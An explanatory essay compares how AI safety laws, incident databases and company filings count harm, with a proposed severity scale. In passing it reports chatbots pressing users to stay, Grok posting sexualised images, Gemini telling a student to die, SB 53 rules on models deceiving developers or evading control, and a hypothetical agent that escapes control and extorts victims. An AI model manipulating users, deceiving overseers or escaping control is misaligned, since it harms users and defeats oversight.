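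Companies can respond by keeping fewer records, and if a chatbot picked up the habit in training, there may be no record that anyone intended it. Outsiders can still examine the chatbot's behavior. De Freitas and colleagues used accounts on the apps, a language model to play the user, a list of goodbyes and two people to read the replies. A regulator could repeat their audit every month at little cost to track how often an app's replies press users to stay, but the audit wouldn't measure how many hours users lose.

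Tests like these are better grounds for an order to stop or a fine than for compensation, because they show how the messages affect users in general, not whether this man would have gone to bed without them. His chat history can help establish that. Otherwise, a court could award every affected user the same small sum, accepting that some would have stayed up anyway.

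## How AI laws and incident records count harm today

A regulator can use tests like these only if some law treats the result as harm. The main AI safety laws in California, New York and the EU define harm differently. No law requires a report for most AI products, and the only records are public databases, which volunteers, researchers and international bodies compile mostly from the news.

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

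California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

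- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition as California's SB 53, as Gluck shows in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Congress has not overridden state AI laws, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya*.

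Degrading pictures do not normally kill people or damage property, so a larger number of victims does not bring a case closer to the threshold for either. The 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women that Grok posted over nine days would have met neither threshold, and they would also have failed the conduct test because users asked for them.

The result is much the same when the conduct is on the list. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, makes fake nude pictures of 100,000 people and threatens to publish them. Half of the victims pay $500 each, and the agent publishes the pictures of the other 50,000. The loss is $25 million, one-fortieth of the threshold, and publishing the pictures adds nothing to it.

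Lawyers could argue that severe mental illness in more than 50 victims meets SB 53's threshold for "serious injury", because the law's list of terms does not define that phrase and other provisions use the narrower "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". They could also argue that victims' lost licence fees might count towards the $1 billion threshold in a state that treats a likeness as property, because the law defines property as "tangible or intangible". At $50 per victim, a single incident would need more than 20 million victims to pass that threshold.

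California also requires developers to report some deception by their models even if it causes no loss or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law can therefore require a report when a model deceives its developer but not when it deceives a lonely user.

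The defence of these laws is that they are meant for catastrophes. SB 53's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and state the aim of warning the public about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most other state AI laws, which deal with issues like bias and discrimination. Nuclear safety inspectors aren't expected to handle sexual harassment complaints at power stations, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, would likewise be a poor judge of humiliating pictures.

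This is a good defence of a narrow law, as long as other laws deal with other harms, but it does not support using the same threshold as a general measure of AI harm. A developer can truthfully report no catastrophic risk under SB 53 without telling the public whether its image generator makes fake nude images of strangers.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly. Its definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

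That last item sets no minimum number of victims and, unlike the others, omits the word "serious". If a hiring system rejects one applicant because of her religion, the incident seems to qualify even if she would have been rejected anyway.

Reporting deadlines depend partly on severity. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists ten days for a death and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to mental or physical health. Under *Article 73* of the Act, a company has two days to report a "widespread infringement". Authorities should therefore hear about a widespread violation of rights sooner than about a single death, which shows that legislators can take the number of victims into account without putting a price on each victim's harm.

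Banks already report many technical failures under other laws. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that financial firms would have to file an extra report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory lending. In finance, then, the Act mainly requires reports of harms that older rules left out.

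But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those companies use to choose employees or decide who gets credit. A nudification app is illegal rather than high-risk, and an ordinary companion chatbot is probably not on the high-risk list. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which might cover a product like Grok but not a small app that runs on another company's model. So the EU's definition could include the nurse in case A, and perhaps the lonely man in case B, but probably no company would have to report either case.

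Even for high-risk systems, the reporting duty has hardly begun to apply. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so companies probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027. As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not seem to have finished its guidance on these reports.

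### Psychological harm from a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. It treats software as a product, and victims do not have to prove that the company was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money they lose because of the agent.

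Personal injury under the directive includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. According to the preamble, purely economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. So the directive covers neither the actor's lost fee in case C nor the nurse's humiliation. If a doctor diagnoses the nurse with depression, the illness does count, and she can also claim for her distress as far as national law allows. She would still have to show that the app was defective, even though it did what its makers intended.

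This medical test is easier for a judge to apply than a general idea of dignity, and fairer to people with little income than a test based on lost wages. But it counts what the colleague did only if the nurse falls ill and can get a diagnosis.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

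### What the databases record about children

The public databases can show what harms people report when no legal definition limits them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three databases to collect 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Most of the incidents came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Two team members classified each incident by the main harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the failure most directly responsible, and settled disagreements by discussion.

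| Main harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 |
| Psychological | 409 |
| Autonomy | 135 |
| Physical injury and health | 85 |
| Privacy and identity | 75 |
| Financial or property | 9 |
| Other categories | 31 |
| Too little information to classify | 112 |

A register limited to financial harm would contain nine of these incidents. If it also covered injuries and illness (the physical category and the psychological incidents that involved self-harm or worsening health), it would contain 229, about one in six.

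Three incidents show how the team chose between categories of harm. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used a nudification app on pictures of their classmates. The team recorded this under dignity rather than psychological harm because the harm was to how others saw the girls. Near Baltimore, a school's weapon detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. He was not injured, so the team recorded the incident under autonomy. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The team recorded this under physical harm because it classified the outcome rather than the relationship that came before it.

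The figure of nine probably understates how often families lose money. Each incident is recorded under only one main harm, so a family that paid for therapy after a nude picture spread would still appear under dignity. Children also rarely have wages to lose, so this group makes it especially easy to argue that measures of economic loss miss most harm.

The dignity category is also narrower than its name suggests. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of its 475 incidents, while the team's separate codes for dehumanisation and stigmatisation contain none. The study therefore provides good evidence that sexual depictions dominate the reports, but little evidence about other attacks on dignity.

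The most reported harms may not be the most common. When journalists cover fake nude pictures at a school, they have an event, a date and usually a police investigation to report. They have none of these when a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, and Jiao and colleagues warn that such harms are probably under-counted. The databases also rely mainly on English-language sources, many entries can involve the same product, and no incident includes the child's own account.

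### What companies tell their investors

Publicly traded companies in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Some economists expect these disclosures to eventually reveal harm to people outside the company, because such harm leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's classifications closely matched a human's. For 1,901 incidents, they could check what a company had disclosed before and after the incident.

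In half of these incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and false answers, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. They reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of all cases.

Company filings record losses that could reach shareholders, so they can cover a harm to dignity and still omit a financial loss that falls on someone else, even when the exact amount is known. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed the type of risk behind the chatbot's message, but never the type behind the lost traffic, which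 threatened the publishers' income. Companies also failed to disclose the relevant risk in 42% of cases of fraud and manipulation, many of which cost the victims money.

The method favors companies because it counts a general warning that AI might produce offensive content as disclosure of every later incident of that type, whether the incident affects one person or a million. The sample also leaves out companies without US stock market filings, which at the time included OpenAI. Five large companies account for 76% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what an incident cost a company, so they cannot tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company little or whether the company should have disclosed it.

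They recommend that companies also report their effects on other people, even when investors lose nothing, or that authorities use fines to turn such harms into financial risks. With fines, the harm would appear in company filings, but readers would learn how much the company might have to pay, not how many people it had degraded.

### Grading harm instead of pricing it

Hospitals grade injuries from minor to unsurvivable without putting a price on them. A register of AI incidents could grade harm to dignity the same way, by recording how many people the harm affected, how severely it affected each one, and whether anyone can undo it. This avoids the difficulties of asking people what they would pay to avoid a harm or accept as compensation for it.

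The following scale, incidents and grades are invented. Raters grade the severity for each person from 0 to 4:

- **0:** no harm
- **1:** a discourtesy, such as printing someone's photograph in a newsletter without asking
- **2:** pressure or deception that changes what someone does
- **3:** degrading treatment, such as sexualising someone without consent
- **4:** degrading treatment that also drives someone from work, school or home

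Three trained raters then read the same reports and grade them separately.

| Incident | People affected | Grades | Middle grade | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's picture, shared on the ward | 1 | 3, 3, 4 | 3 | No |
| Similar picture, deleted before anyone else saw it | 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Chatbot makes users feel guilty at bedtime | 10,000 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | Partly |

Suppose companies must report any incident with a middle grade of 3 or more, and any with a middle grade of 2 that affects at least 1,000 people. They have two days to report harm that nobody can undo and 15 days to report other harm. Under these rules, the maker of the app that produced the nurse's picture has two days to report it, the chatbot company has 15 days, and the deleted picture does not go on the register.

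A register should keep the grade and the number of people in separate columns, because the grades only rank harms, and a 3 isn't necessarily three times as bad as a 1. Multiplying the two would give the nurse's picture a score of 3 and the chatbot's messages a score of 20,000, as if the messages were more than 6,000 times as bad.

The raters disagree most about the deleted picture, and more training would not necessarily help. The rater who gave it a 3 was grading the man's act, and the rater who gave it a 0 was grading its effect on the woman. Whoever writes the scale has to choose which of these it measures. The disagreement about the chatbot is smaller but matters more, because if one of the two raters who chose 2 had chosen 1, the company would not have to report anything.

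Real raters also disagree to some extent. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on 150 of their incidents before the raters discussed them, using statistics on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.73 on the kind of harm, 0.67 on what had failed and 0.58 on whether a feared worst outcome was plausible. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Raters agreed least on the boundaries between similar failures, such as improper and malicious use. A register would therefore be more reliable if raters recorded what happened to the victim and left blame to an investigation.

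Grading every picture separately would be impractical for an app that produces thousands. According to act legal, the AI Act lets companies combine similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. A register of dignitary harms could allow the same.

### When a whole group is the target

Some degrading material has no individual victim to list in an incident record's column for people affected. Suppose an image generator draws members of one ethnic minority nearly every time it is asked for a picture of a thief. None of the faces belongs to a real person, but on Jeremy Waldron's account of hate speech, the pictures can still weaken the minority's assurance that their neighbours will treat them as equals.

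AI incident databases hardly record stereotyping and similar harms to groups. Jiao and colleagues classified the wider social harm of their 1,331 incidents and found only two cases each of stereotyping, group stigmatisation and group marginalisation. These low counts are weak evidence that such harms are rare, because a stereotype that appears in thousands of separate AI answers seldom produces an incident that a newspaper can report.

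Company filings have changed more. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as representational harm, meaning discrimination or toxic content that affects groups or society. Since then, the figure has been 3%. The drop followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new EU rules, and the study cannot separate their effects. It shows that companies can recognise such harms in writing when they have a reason to, although the later period had only 62 cases.

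A regulator can measure group harm by sampling an AI system's output instead of looking for victims. The people who rate the samples then need criteria for what is demeaning. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tried to break contested ideas like this into parts that a rater can look for. One of their definitions of hate-based rhetoric requires both a reference to a group, such as a religious minority, and a hateful expression, such as a slur, a negative stereotype or a comparison with animals or disease.

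Such criteria are hard to write clearly. An expert spent about 15 hours judging three versions, two produced with AI and one adapted from published research, and scored each of them one out of five for clarity. This is the opinion of one person, who was also a co-author, but it suggests that a regulator should test its criteria on real examples before penalising anyone under them.

In the case of the thief, a regulator could request 1,000 pictures and count how many show the minority. If the number falls from 600 to 150 after the company changes the model, the regulator has measured an improvement without putting a price on the harm or identifying a victim. Raters may still disagree about when an uneven result becomes demeaning, and members of the minority may judge it differently from outsiders. The regulator should therefore publish both groups' ratings instead of averaging them.

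The share of pictures that demean a minority, together with an estimate of how many people saw them, is a more sensible measure of harm than counting every member of the minority as a victim. For a group of ten million people, counting every member would make one offensive picture look worse than everything Grok posted in January 2026. The more sensible measure could justify a fine or an order to change the model, but hardly individual compensation, because no member of the group could show that a picture was of them.
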